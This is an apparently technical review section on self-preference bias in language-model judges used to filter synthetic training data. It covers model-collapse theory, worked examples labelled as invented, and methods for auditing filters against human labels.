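Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied a loop that involves no retraining. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model listed the errors in its translation, rewrote it, and kept the new version only if it scored it higher than the old one. This went on for ten steps. A perfect translation scored 0, each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The measure was

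self-bias = average of (the model's score for its own output − an outside score)

The outside score usually came from BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with one written by a human. As a check, a graduate student scored Yoruba translations that three of the models had produced before the first refinement and after the tenth. Measured against the student's scores, self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations had not measurably improved.

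One sentence to be translated described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. Two refinements changed "at this point" to "presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but didn't correct the description of the rats. GPT-4 then gave the translation a perfect score of 0, while the human rater still gave it −11.

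Self-bias in this sense is not necessarily self-preference bias, because a judge that overlooks errors in anyone's translation would also show it. In a test that comes closer to measuring self-preference, GPT-4 and Gemini initially scored a separate system's translations lower than the outside measure did. After the models paraphrased these translations, the scores they gave rose relative to the outside measure, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models rated them as better. The models may have favored their own wording or just missed the errors they had introduced.

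Xu and colleagues also examined the selection step of self-rewarding training, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the one it scores highest. The table shows the self-bias of three smaller models on Yoruba translations.

| Candidates per sentence | DeepSeekMoE 16B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
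| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Self-bias rises with the number of candidates, except for a dip at four candidates with Mixtral. This can happen even if the judge becomes no more biased. A score is the sum of an answer's quality and the judge's error, so the highest-scored candidate tends to have a large error in its favour. If quality and error vary equally and independently, and the judge is right on average, it will overrate its top pick by 0.7 standard deviations with 4 candidates and by 1.5 with 32. Accepting a refinement only when its score rises has the same effect at each step, which probably explains part of the growth in self-bias over the ten steps.

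In this calculation, the quality of the top pick rises by as much as the error, so growing self-bias doesn't prove that selection makes the data worse. The size of the self-bias is more worrying than its growth. No translation can score above 0, so a self-bias of 20.9 means Llama 2's chosen translations averaged −20.9 or lower on the outside measure, close to the minimum. A self-rewarding pipeline would train on them as its best examples. Xu and colleagues expected such training to increase the bias further but did not test this.

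### When filtering prevents model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) used a single round of retraining to study whether an imperfect filter can prevent collapse.

Their first generator was a small model that computed the eigenvalues of matrices, a task where a program can check every answer. Its default answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. The generator often produced an accurate answer without ranking it first. At least one of its 50 leading candidates was within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%.

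New models then trained on the generator's answers. Without filtering, the new model did worse than the generator even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on. A filter that kept only correct answers nearly doubled the accuracy. Imperfect filters also helped. A filter that kept every correct answer could let through about half of the wrong ones, and the new model would still match the generator.

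For a simplified problem with two classes, Feng and colleagues proved that training succeeds if

p < 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

Here p is the share of wrong labels before filtering, φ is the chance that the filter keeps a correct label, and ψ is the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The condition is that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. A filter that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones meets this condition if fewer than 75% of the labels are wrong before filtering. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a filter that decides on each example independently.

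A judge that overrates its own mistakes has a high ψ. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers 86% of the time. If a filter kept wrong answers at that rate and kept every correct one, the limit on the error rate would be 54%, barely above the 50% limit with no filter.

A second experiment is more favourable to self-selection. Llama 2 wrote news summaries, and the filter kept those with the lowest perplexity for either Llama 2 or a Llama 3 model that was better at summarising. Training on Llama 2's own selection produced a model that outperformed the generator, while training on Llama 3's selection worked about as well as training on a random one. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn, which supports the idea that familiar text can suit a closely related student. However, the summaries covered many articles that the generator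 had not trained on, so the new model had new information to learn from, which repeating the process on the same articles would not provide.

### Convergence to a biased verifier

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the loop over many rounds in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. A model generates data, a verifier (their term for the judge or checker) accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. They found that filtering can improve a model at first by removing noise, but that the model eventually converges to the verifier's best guess at the truth, which they call its "knowledge center".

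Their theorem applies to linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. It makes several assumptions:

- The verifier never changes. It accepts a data point if the point is close enough to what its own weights predict.
- The true weights lie within a fixed distance of the verifier's weights.
- After the first round, the model trains only on newly generated data that passed the filter.
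- The inputs follow a special design that lets each direction of the problem evolve separately.
- The number of accepted examples grows without limit from round to round.

Under these conditions, the expected distance between the model's weights and the verifier's shrinks to zero. The model converges to the truth if the verifier is exactly right, but may improve and then get worse again if the verifier is slightly wrong.

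A small example shows the mechanism. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the paper. The true value is 0, and the model draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The verifier accepts values within 1 of 0.5, so between −0.5 and 1.5. The model then sets its mean to the average of the accepted values and keeps its standard deviation at 1. With very large samples,

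new mean = m + [f(−0.5 − m) − f(1.5 − m)] ÷ [F(1.5 − m) − F(−0.5 − m)]

where m is the old mean, f is the height of the standard bell curve and F is the share of it below a given point. Starting from m = 0, the first step is (0.352 − 0.130) ÷ 0.625 = 0.36. The mean then moves to 0.46, 0.49 and on towards 0.5.

The verifier accepts 62% of the values in the first round and 68% in the later ones, so the pass rate rises as the model moves away from the truth. This model started at the truth, so retraining could not improve it. A model that starts at −1 improves greatly in the first round, reaching 0.11, but then moves farther from the truth, to 0.39 and 0.47. Stopping after the first round would have been best, but someone who had only the verifier's scores would see steady progress.

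A more lenient verifier slows the drift but doesn't change the value the mean approaches. If the verifier accepts values within 2 of 0.5, the mean moves from 0 to 0.12, 0.21 and 0.28, and continues toward 0.5. Yi and colleagues prove, for the same one-dimensional setting, that the mean never settles if the filter has a limit on only one side. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to longer answers, however long they get, and the filter keeps everything above a fixed score. The answers could then keep getting longer until something else limits their length.

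Yi and colleagues confirmed the drift in a simulated regression over 60 rounds with a biased verifier. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's FID, a measure of distance from real images, fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. Their language experiment, with a 135-million-parameter model, supports only the early gains. Its filter compared each summary with a human-written reference, so the experiment doesn't test what a biased language model judge would do.

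### Losing variety

The example keeps the model's standard deviation fixed, but a real model also learns how varied its data are. If this model also refitted its standard deviation, it would fall from 1 to 0.53 after one round and 0.45 after two, because the filter removes the extremes.

A common defence against model collapse is to add new data to the old instead of replacing the old. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) summarises earlier work on unfiltered data, which showed that a model gets worse without limit when each round replaces the data, but only by a bounded amount when the data accumulate. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, proved that selecting the samples closest to a fixed target removes this protection. For normally distributed data, the mean still converges to the target and the variance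 to zero, though more slowly than when the data are replaced.

They also retrained image generators for ten rounds. Two of their filters compared the generated images with an unrepresentative sample of real ones. On CIFAR-10, these filters led to FIDs of 115 and 116, compared with 106 for random selection (lower is better). The same two filters also did worse than random selection on a second dataset, but better on a collection of faces. With representative samples, filtering reduced the damage from retraining. These filters aren't language model judges, but the result shows that a filter that favors a narrow range of data can be worse than no filter over several rounds.

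### What limits the drift

Fresh human data pulls the model back towards the truth. In the invented example, if half of each training set is new human data with a mean of 0, the model settles at about 0.21 instead of 0.5. But if the human data has to pass the same verifier, the model settles at 0.42, because the verifier also accepts human data selectively, which removes most of the data's corrective effect.

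A biased filter can also reduce the amount of human data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the share of real data that remains after a filter tries to remove synthetic text. The same formula works for a quality judge:

human share after filtering = αh ÷ [αh + (1 − α)s]

where α is the human share before filtering, h is the chance that the filter keeps a human text and s is the chance that it keeps a model-written one. If half of the pool is human and the judge keeps 40% of the human texts and 60% of the others, the human share falls to 40%. Setting aside a fixed quota of human text that doesn't go through the judge would prevent this loss.

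An outside check can correct the drift if it uses information that the judge lacks. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, self-bias was lower and the translations did improve when the feedback came from a metric with access to the human translation.

Changing the judge is less dependable because, as with a panel, it helps only if the judges err in different directions. If verifiers centred on 0.5 and −0.5 take turns in the example, the mean ends up alternating between about 0.28 and −0.28, which is better than settling at 0.5.

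If the judge changes along with the model, the drift could continue indefinitely. For example, if the verifier's centre is always 0.5 above the model's current mean, the mean rises by 0.36 every round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the current model is the judge and scores each answer by the log-probability it assigns to that answer. Each round therefore makes already likely answers more likely. This can help when likely answers are usually correct, but it provides no way to detect when a likely answer is wrong.

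### Evidence from larger models

In the most direct recent test on language models, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a cynical view of people, and trained each new generation on the previous one's output. When the models imitated this output with no judge selecting it, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In the version with free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. This agrees with the theory of Yi and colleagues, in which retraining shifts the model in a particular direction only if a verifier selects the data.

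Preference training gave a different result. In each round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if a judge always preferred the latest model's text. Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous model, sometimes to an extreme, though the answers often remained coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model.

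Restarting the model each round may not be enough when a biased judge selects the data. In Yi's theory, the model is already refitted from scratch every round, and the verifier's bias reaches it only through the data. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tested an absolute preference for the latest model rather than a judge that weighs quality and adds a small bonus for familiar text.

Some biases can also grow without a judge. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that training on synthetic data widened a gap between demographic groups while perplexity improved and general performance stayed stable. The gap grew more, and more steadily, when the same model was updated repeatedly. Average benchmark scores are therefore a poor way to detect this drift.

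Current pipelines can differ from these loops in ways that should slow the drift. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes one that starts from a verified set such as human data, keeps all verified data from earlier rounds, gets its answers from a stronger model and fine-tunes the same base model each time. However, a stronger model with a consistent bias would add that bias in every round.

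The theory of filtered retraining still relies on simple cases, and *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) again uses linear regression. Roe and colleagues test models of up to 70 billion parameters, but use small datasets and single-turn prompts. None of these studies trains a current large model for several rounds on data selected by a judge with a measured self-preference bias. The direction of the drift is therefore easier to predict than its size. Running only a few rounds isn't much protection, since the first round in the worked example covers 71% of the distance to the verifier's centre.

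## Checking a filter against held-out human judgments

To check whether a filter favours the judge's own text, a team can have people label a sample of items and compare their verdicts with the filter's. This can detect the bias if the team calculates error rates separately for each generator, which often takes more than a thousand labels per generator. The overall agreement rate, which teams usually report, hardly changes when a judge favours its own text.

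### How a biased filter can agree with people

Suppose, in an invented example, that the judge wrote half of the texts in a pool, and that people would reject 20% of the judge's texts and 20% of the others. Among the texts that people would reject, the filter wrongly keeps 25% of the judge's own and 15% of the others. It also wrongly drops 10% of the texts that people would accept in both groups. The table gives the resulting errors as shares of all texts in each group.

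| | Judge's own texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad texts that the filter keeps | 5% | 3% |
| Good texts that the filter drops | 8% | 8% |
| Agreement with people | 87% | 89% |

Overall, the filter agrees with people 88% of the time. If it kept only 15% of the bad texts from both sources, agreement would be 89%, so the bias lowers agreement by only one point. A filter that kept 20% of the bad texts from both sources would have no bias and would also agree with people 88% of the time.

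Measuring agreement separately for each generator may not reveal the bias either. A judge that overrates its own texts lets more of the bad ones through but also drops fewer of the good ones. If it drops 7.5% of its own good texts instead of 10%, the two effects cancel and agreement is 89% in both groups. The filter still keeps 79% of the judge's own texts and only 75% of the others, which are just as good. This may be why InternVL, despite its extreme self-preference, matched human caption ratings nearly as well as GPT-4o did.

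Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges scoring groups of items that did not differ, and counted how often an ordinary statistical test on the judge's scores found a difference. This should happen 5% of the time. For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, false findings were most common when agreement between judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because, when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic error can produce a statistically significant difference. For yes-or-no verdicts, which are what a filter produces, higher agreement lowered the risk, but a judge with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

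He also constructed an example in which a student tests two versions of a program that gives feedback on practice job interviews. One version is instructed to write plainly, which makes its feedback 1.5 points better out of 25 but also shorter. The judge rewards length, so it scores the plain version 0.08 points lower, hiding the improvement, even though its agreement with human labels is 0.83. A bonus for the judge's own text would have the same effect.

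DeShong and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a final test for their dental-coaching judges. Experts would grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores, and a judge would pass if its agreement with the experts was indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. This would test general competence well, but the biased filter in the table could pass it. A small sample would also make passing easier, because only a large shortfall in agreement would be detectable.

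### Designing a check that can find the bias

The team should draw its sample before the filter runs. If it checks only the kept items, which the next model will train on, it can't tell whether the filter is lenient toward the judge's own texts or the judge generates worse texts. In the example from the table, people would reject 6.5% of the judge's own kept texts and 4.0% of the other kept texts. Now suppose the filter is unbiased and wrongly keeps 15% of the bad texts from both sources, but the judge generates worse texts, so people reject 30% of them before filtering. People would then reject 6.7% of the judge's kept texts and 4.0% of the others, almost the same as with the biased filter. A sample of kept items also omits the good texts that the filter threw away.

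For each item, the team should record the generator and the filter's decision but hide both from the raters. Length is worth recording too. According to *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) found that clinical judges may favour AI answers over human ones partly because of length and writing style, so a gap between generators can partly reflect a difference in length.

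The team can then compare two error rates across generators:

- The false-pass rate is the share of human-rejected items that the filter keeps.
- The false-rejection rate is the share of human-accepted items that the filter drops.

A judge that inflates scores for its own text will have a higher false-pass rate and a lower false-rejection rate for that text than for other text. If both rates are higher for its own text, the judge may simply be worse at assessing that kind of text.

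The number of human-rejected items needed in each group follows from a standard formula:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-pass rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to invented rates, not rates measured in a study.

| False-pass rates | Rejected items per group | Labelled items per group, if people reject 20% |
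|---|---|---|
| 25% and 15% | about 250 | about 1,250 |
| 20% and 15% | about 900 | about 4,500 |

If people reject only 5% of the items, detecting even the larger gap requires about 5,000 labels per group. Most published checks are far smaller. For instance, the human check of Zhou and colleagues' training examples found only four bad ones, too few to compare generators.

A team can combine both errors into one figure, net leniency, by subtracting the share of texts that people accept from the share that the filter keeps. In the version of the example where agreement was 89% for both groups, net leniency is −1 point for the judge's own texts and −5 points for the others. About 1,100 labels per group would be enough to detect this 4-point difference, which the agreement rates don't show.

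These comparisons work best when the filter and the raters apply a similar standard. If the filter keeps only the top 5% of a pool, people will find most of the texts it drops acceptable, and the false-rejection rate will be high for every generator. In that case, raters should score the texts with the filter's rubric. The team can then take texts with the same human score and compare how often the filter keeps those from each generator.

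One generator's mistakes can be harder to spot, as may have happened with the Rust proofs, and this can produce a clear difference in false-pass rates even without bias. The team can test for this without extra human labels by running an unrelated judge on the same sample, with its threshold set to keep the same share of items. If that judge also passes more of the same generator's bad texts, subtle mistakes are a more likely explanation than bias.

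Comparing two judges can even require fewer labels. A bad text that both judges keep, or both drop, doesn't change the difference between their numbers of false passes, so only the items on which they disagree need labels. If they disagree on 1,000 items in a sample of 10,000, labelling those 1,000 is enough to find out which judge lets through more bad text from each generator. The team would not learn either judge's false-pass rate this way, and it could also miss a preference that the two judges share, such as a liking for model-written text in general.

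The labels used to check a filter must also play no part in tuning it. Arawjo warns that adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at even a few disagreements makes those items unsuitable for measuring the judge's errors. A team that changes its filter after a check therefore needs fresh labels to test the change. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group, the minimum for his statistical corrections to work reliably, but detecting the gaps in the table would take far more.

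### A judge almost as reliable as a physician

A German medical benchmark shows that high agreement and apparent favouritism can occur together. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), five models filled in the missing term on 3,800 study flashcards. Ten physicians marked the 19,000 answers right or wrong. Two physicians worked on most questions, and a third stepped in where those two disagreed. Nine language models then marked the same answers.

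All ten physicians rated a subset of 200 questions. On these, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority verdict with a kappa of 0.694. Individual physicians agreed with the majority verdict of their nine colleagues with an average kappa of 0.709, so by this measure the model was nearly as reliable as a physician.

The team looked for favouritism by comparing each judge's verdicts on an answer with the average verdict of judges from other model families. Four of the five models that had written answers marked their own correct more often than outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, did so 4.4 points less often. Judges were also more favourable to a sibling model's answers in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 6.2 points less favourable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge closest to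 the physicians, must therefore have been at least 4 points more favourable to its sibling's answers than outside judges were.

The comparison is between judges and doesn't use the physicians' labels, so it doesn't yet prove bias. It also doesn't subtract a judge's general leniency, so a judge that marks too many answers correct, whoever wrote them, would appear to favour itself. For Gemini 3 Flash, the outside judges may be wrong, since each of them agreed with the physicians less than Gemini did.

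The physicians' labels could settle the question, because the physicians rejected at least 1,260 answers from each of the five models, and detecting a difference between false-pass rates of 20% and 15% takes only about 900. Anyone with the data could calculate each judge's false-pass rate for each model's answers, and the team plans to release the data when the paper is published. The 200 questions used for the agreement figures would be too few, since they probably include only about 70 rejected answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

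*The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports a much larger self-preference in medical answers, but that result cannot yet be checked against held-out human judgments because the study's blinded physician review is incomplete.

The German study also let raters abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two judges that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. A filter check usually has to leave out items that the raters can't judge, so it will cover the hardest items least. The bias may matter most on those items, since strong models often prefer their own wrong answers on problems they couldn't solve.

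### When the raters are wrong or disagree

In the same study, two physicians agreed on about 84% of the answers on average, with a kappa of 0.612. The experts who validated Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs reached a similar level of agreement, 0.64. Disagreement like this makes a filter's bias harder to find, even if the raters are unbiased.

Suppose each rater mislabels 10% of items at random. Two such raters would agree on 82% of items, slightly less often than the physicians did. In the example with false-pass rates of 25% and 15%, many of the texts a rater rejects are now good texts with a wrong label. The filter correctly keeps most of those, which raises the measured false-pass rates to 45% and 38%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and detecting it takes about 3,000 labelled items per group instead of 1,250.

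The team could have two people label every item and call in a third when they disagree, as Philipp's team did for most questions. This reduces the label error rate to about 3% and the number of items needed to about 1,800 per group, but it takes roughly 3,900 labels. If the only aim is to detect a gap, labeling more items once each takes fewer labels overall. To measure how much bad text the filter lets through as well, the team needs the more accurate labels, because single labels would make a false-pass rate of 15% look like 38%.

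Raters' errors are not always random, because people can favour or dislike machine-written text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of creative writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) write short passages in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Two groups of readers, 516 people with a college education and 28 trained writers, then compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a second round, the AI passages came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned on each author's complete works.

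The table gives odds ratios for writing quality. A value above 1 means readers preferred the AI passages, and the number in brackets is the approximate share of choices that went to the AI passage.

| Readers | AI with instructions and examples | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| General readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Trained writers | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |

The general readers and the trained writers would therefore give opposite verdicts on a filter that lets through a lot of ordinary AI prose. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another (kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers). Hiring experts doesn't fully solve the problem, because they too preferred the AI passages once the models had been fine-tuned on the authors' books. That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since the fine-tuned passages may have been better.

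People's taste for machine text varies by genre. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues that Żatuchin reanalysed, people chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 36% of the time. A team can't assume that a preference measured on literary prose will apply to the text it is filtering.

If raters share the judge's taste, the check can miss the bias. The judge in the earlier example wrongly keeps a quarter of its own bad texts. If raters also accept half of the wrongly kept texts because they are smoothly written, those texts no longer count as bad, and the measured false-pass rate falls from 25% to 14%. The rate for other texts is 15%, so the filter appears fair.

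Raters who dislike a model's style can make a fair filter look biased. Suppose the filter wrongly keeps 15% of the bad texts from both sources, but the raters reject a tenth of the model's good texts because of their style. The filter keeps most of those texts, and they count as errors, so its measured false-pass rate for the model's texts rises to 36%. Chakrabarty's trained writers seem to have disliked AI style. Before the models were fine-tuned, the more confidently detection software classified a passage as AI-written, the less likely the writers were to choose it. Hiding the generator's name from raters doesn't prevent this if they can recognise the style.

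To reduce the influence of taste, the team can ask raters to give a reason for each rejection, then calculate separate false-pass rates for factual errors and poor style. Judging whether a caption gives the wrong colour for a car depends much less on taste than judging whether it reads well. If style is the main reason for filtering, the team has to decide whose taste should count, however large the sample is.

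Detection software also can't reliably identify who wrote the texts in a sample of web pages. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the detector Pangram identified 97% of the AI passages written from instructions but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. It is safer to add texts of known origin to the sample, ideally human and model versions of the same material.

### An audit of recaptioned images

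A version of this check for images and captions already exists for one large collection. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model to recaption about 490 million images, then compared samples of the new captions with other public captions for the same images. A larger Qwen model split the first 64 words of each caption into single claims, such as a claim about an object or the lighting. That model and Google's Gemma then checked each claim against the image.

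Seven volunteers checked a small sample of the claims for images from one web collection, CC12M. They didn't know which model had written the caption or what the judges had decided. They first confirmed, without seeing the image, that the caption made the claim. They then compared the claim with the image without seeing the caption, which helps keep fluent writing from influencing the verdict. The table shows the share of claims that each judge found unsupported and the volunteers' verdicts. Most of the volunteers' remaining verdicts were "uncertain".

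| Captions | Unsupported, Qwen judge | Unsupported, Gemma judge | Supported, volunteers | "No" from volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Qwen captions | 3.0% | 6.6% | 78.4% of 111 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6.9% | 9.7% | 70.2% of 47 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.4% | 2.8% | 70.0% of 20 | 1 |
| PixelProse | 12.9% | 16.1% | 59.0% of 39 | 6 |

The volunteers found support for the new captions 8.2 percentage points more often than for LLaVA-NeXT's. The 95% interval for this gap is about −7 to +23 points by a standard calculation, so the new captions could also be slightly less accurate. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because the calculation treats all verdicts as independent, and some claims received two. Confirming a gap of this size would take about 450 verdicts on each set of captions.

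It is unclear from the judges' results whether Qwen favours captions from its own family. Qwen's rate of unsupported claims was lower than Gemma's by 3.6 points for the new captions, 2.8 for LLaVA-NeXT's and 3.2 for PixelProse's, and the similarity of these gaps suggests almost no favouritism. But Qwen found 55% fewer unsupported claims than Gemma in the new captions, compared with only 29% and 20% fewer in the other two sets. If most of the claims that Gemma rejected were wrong, Qwen missed a larger share of its own family's mistakes. If Gemma wrongly rejects about 3% of all claims, however, Qwen may not favour its own family at all.

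Human labels could show which of these readings is correct, but there are far too few of them. The volunteers said "no" only nine times in 217 verdicts, and never about the new captions, so nobody can calculate a false-pass rate for those. Qwen and Gemma agreed with the volunteers on about 85% and 84% of 43 claims. As in the invented example, agreement would be a poor measure of favouritism even with a larger sample.

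Unsupported claims are so rare here that a simple random sample would be inefficient. If the judges' estimates of 3.0% and 6.6% are roughly right, finding 250 unsupported claims in the new captions would require labelling 3,800 to 8,300 claims. Oh and colleagues already have verdicts from two judges on every sampled claim, so they could concentrate the human labels on claims where the judges disagree. To estimate the false-pass rates as well, they would add a smaller random sample of the remaining claims and weight each verdict to account for how likely its claim was to be chosen.

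### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

People can't label a pool of millions of texts, but a small number of human labels can correct estimates based on the judge's labels for the whole pool. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this, prediction-powered inference, in *Science*, in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for a share such as the proportion of acceptable texts:

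corrected share = judge's share in the pool − average of (judge's label − human label) in the sample

Each label is 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for an unacceptable one. Suppose the filter's judge accepts 77.0% of 50,000 texts. In a random sample of 1,250 of the 50,000, the judge accepts 76.2% and people accept 79.0%. The judge's rate is 2.8 points too low in the sample, so the estimated share of all 50,000 texts that people would accept is 77.0 + 2.8 = 79.8%. The team doesn't need to know why the judge errs to make this correction. In Arawjo's example with the interview feedback, the plain version was 0.08 points behind before correction. A correction based on 15 human labels per version put it 1.43 points ahead (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32), close to the true lead of 1.5.

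A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the judge's labels a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the pool − judge's share in the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the same as the first formula, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge. The method estimates from the data which λ gives the most precise result, so a poor judge has little influence.

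The gain in precision is useful but modest. With the error rates from the first table, 1,250 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 2.2 points for the judge's own texts. The unweighted formula reduces this to 2.0 points and the weighted one to about 1.8. Arawjo expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels:

effective labels = human labels ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels ÷ all items)]

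where ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With a ρ² of 0.4, the 1,250 labels are worth about 2,050. He recommends aiming for at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

If a filter may have a self-preference bias, the team has to make the correction separately for each generator. In the first example, the filter keeps 77% of the judge's own texts and 75% of the others, while people accept 80% of both. A single correction for the whole pool would add 4 points to each figure, giving 81% and 79%, so the judge's own texts would still appear better by 2 points.

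The method doesn't much reduce the number of human labels needed to detect the bias. The average difference between judge and human labels in the sample is the net leniency from earlier, and it can be computed only from items that both have labelled. Millions of additional judge labels improve the estimate of how good the texts are, but they provide little information about whether the judge treats its own texts differently.

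The sample must also be random within each generator's texts. If the team picks convenient items, or chooses each new item based on earlier labels, the standard formula may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption.

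The correction applies only to averages. It can show that about 80% of the judge's own texts are acceptable, but it can't identify which of the kept texts are bad. It also treats the human labels as correct, so if the raters overrate smooth prose as the judge does, the corrected share will also be too high.

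## Choosing and adjusting a filter to reduce the bias

The simplest remedy is to have one model write and an unrelated model judge. This adds almost no work or expense if another capable judge is available, so it makes sense to try it first.

### A judge unrelated to the generator

An unrelated judge has none of its own text in the pool to favor, which can remove a large bias. In the worst case that Pombal and colleagues found, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to overrate its own outputs than those of unrelated models. A ratio like this can come from small error rates, such as 2% against 0.1%, so a filter operator can't use it alone to estimate how much bad text would get through. For images, BLIP's results improved when its captioner and filter did not share parameters.

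Switching judges does little to reduce a shared preference for model-written text. In the experiment with product descriptions, this shared preference was far larger than the judges' preference for their own text, so a different judge would have left most of the bias.

Models from different developers can also be related. Several of the captioning models that Koyama and colleagues tested share an image component as well as a language model. Molmo, Phi-3.5-Vision and two of the LLaVA models use the same CLIP network to process images, so they could misread a picture in the same way. Neither component is public for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

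When the parts are unknown, the team can build a small generator-by-judge matrix from texts of known origin and check whether one candidate judge favours a particular generator more than the others do. This needs no human labels, but it can't detect a preference that all the candidate judges share.

Sometimes a team has to use the same model for writing and judging, perhaps because its licence or budget allows only one. Yang and colleagues identify three of their 20 models as suitable judges: DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B. Each had at least 80% accuracy on easy pairs and a β within 0.08 of zero. Since β also depends on how consistently a judge chooses, and the test used general questions in English, the team should repeat the measurement on its own data.

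### Combining several judges

If five judges score every text and only one adds a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations to A's text, averaging their scores reduces the bonus to 0.06 standard deviations. In the opening example, this would lower A's share of the top fifth from 60% to about 52%.

Koyama and colleagues built Pomms, an ensemble of this kind for captions. An algorithm adds vision-language models one at a time, and a simple regression weights each one. The team fitted the weights to about 26,000 human ratings from the Nebula collection, so this remedy requires human labels.

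The table compares GPT-4o with successively larger versions of Pomms. Kendall's τ measures how closely a judge's ranking of captions matches people's, where 100 is a perfect match. The ratings in Flickr8k-Expert, another caption collection, were not used to fit the weights.

| Judge | τ on Nebula | τ on Flickr8k-Expert | Philautia score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
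| The same plus Eagle2 | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| The same plus LLaVA-OneVision | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| The same plus DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
| The same plus Qwen2.5-VL | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.52 |
| The same plus Phi-3.5-Vision | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.42 |

The team chose the five-model version because its philautia score, 0.15, is the closest to zero. With four or more models, the score varies between −0.19 and 0.52 without a clear trend, so the 0.15 is probably partly luck. The three-model version looks like a better choice for a filter. It needs three model runs per caption instead of five, and it agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o did on both collections, whereas the five-model version did 2.5 points worse on Flickr8k-Expert.

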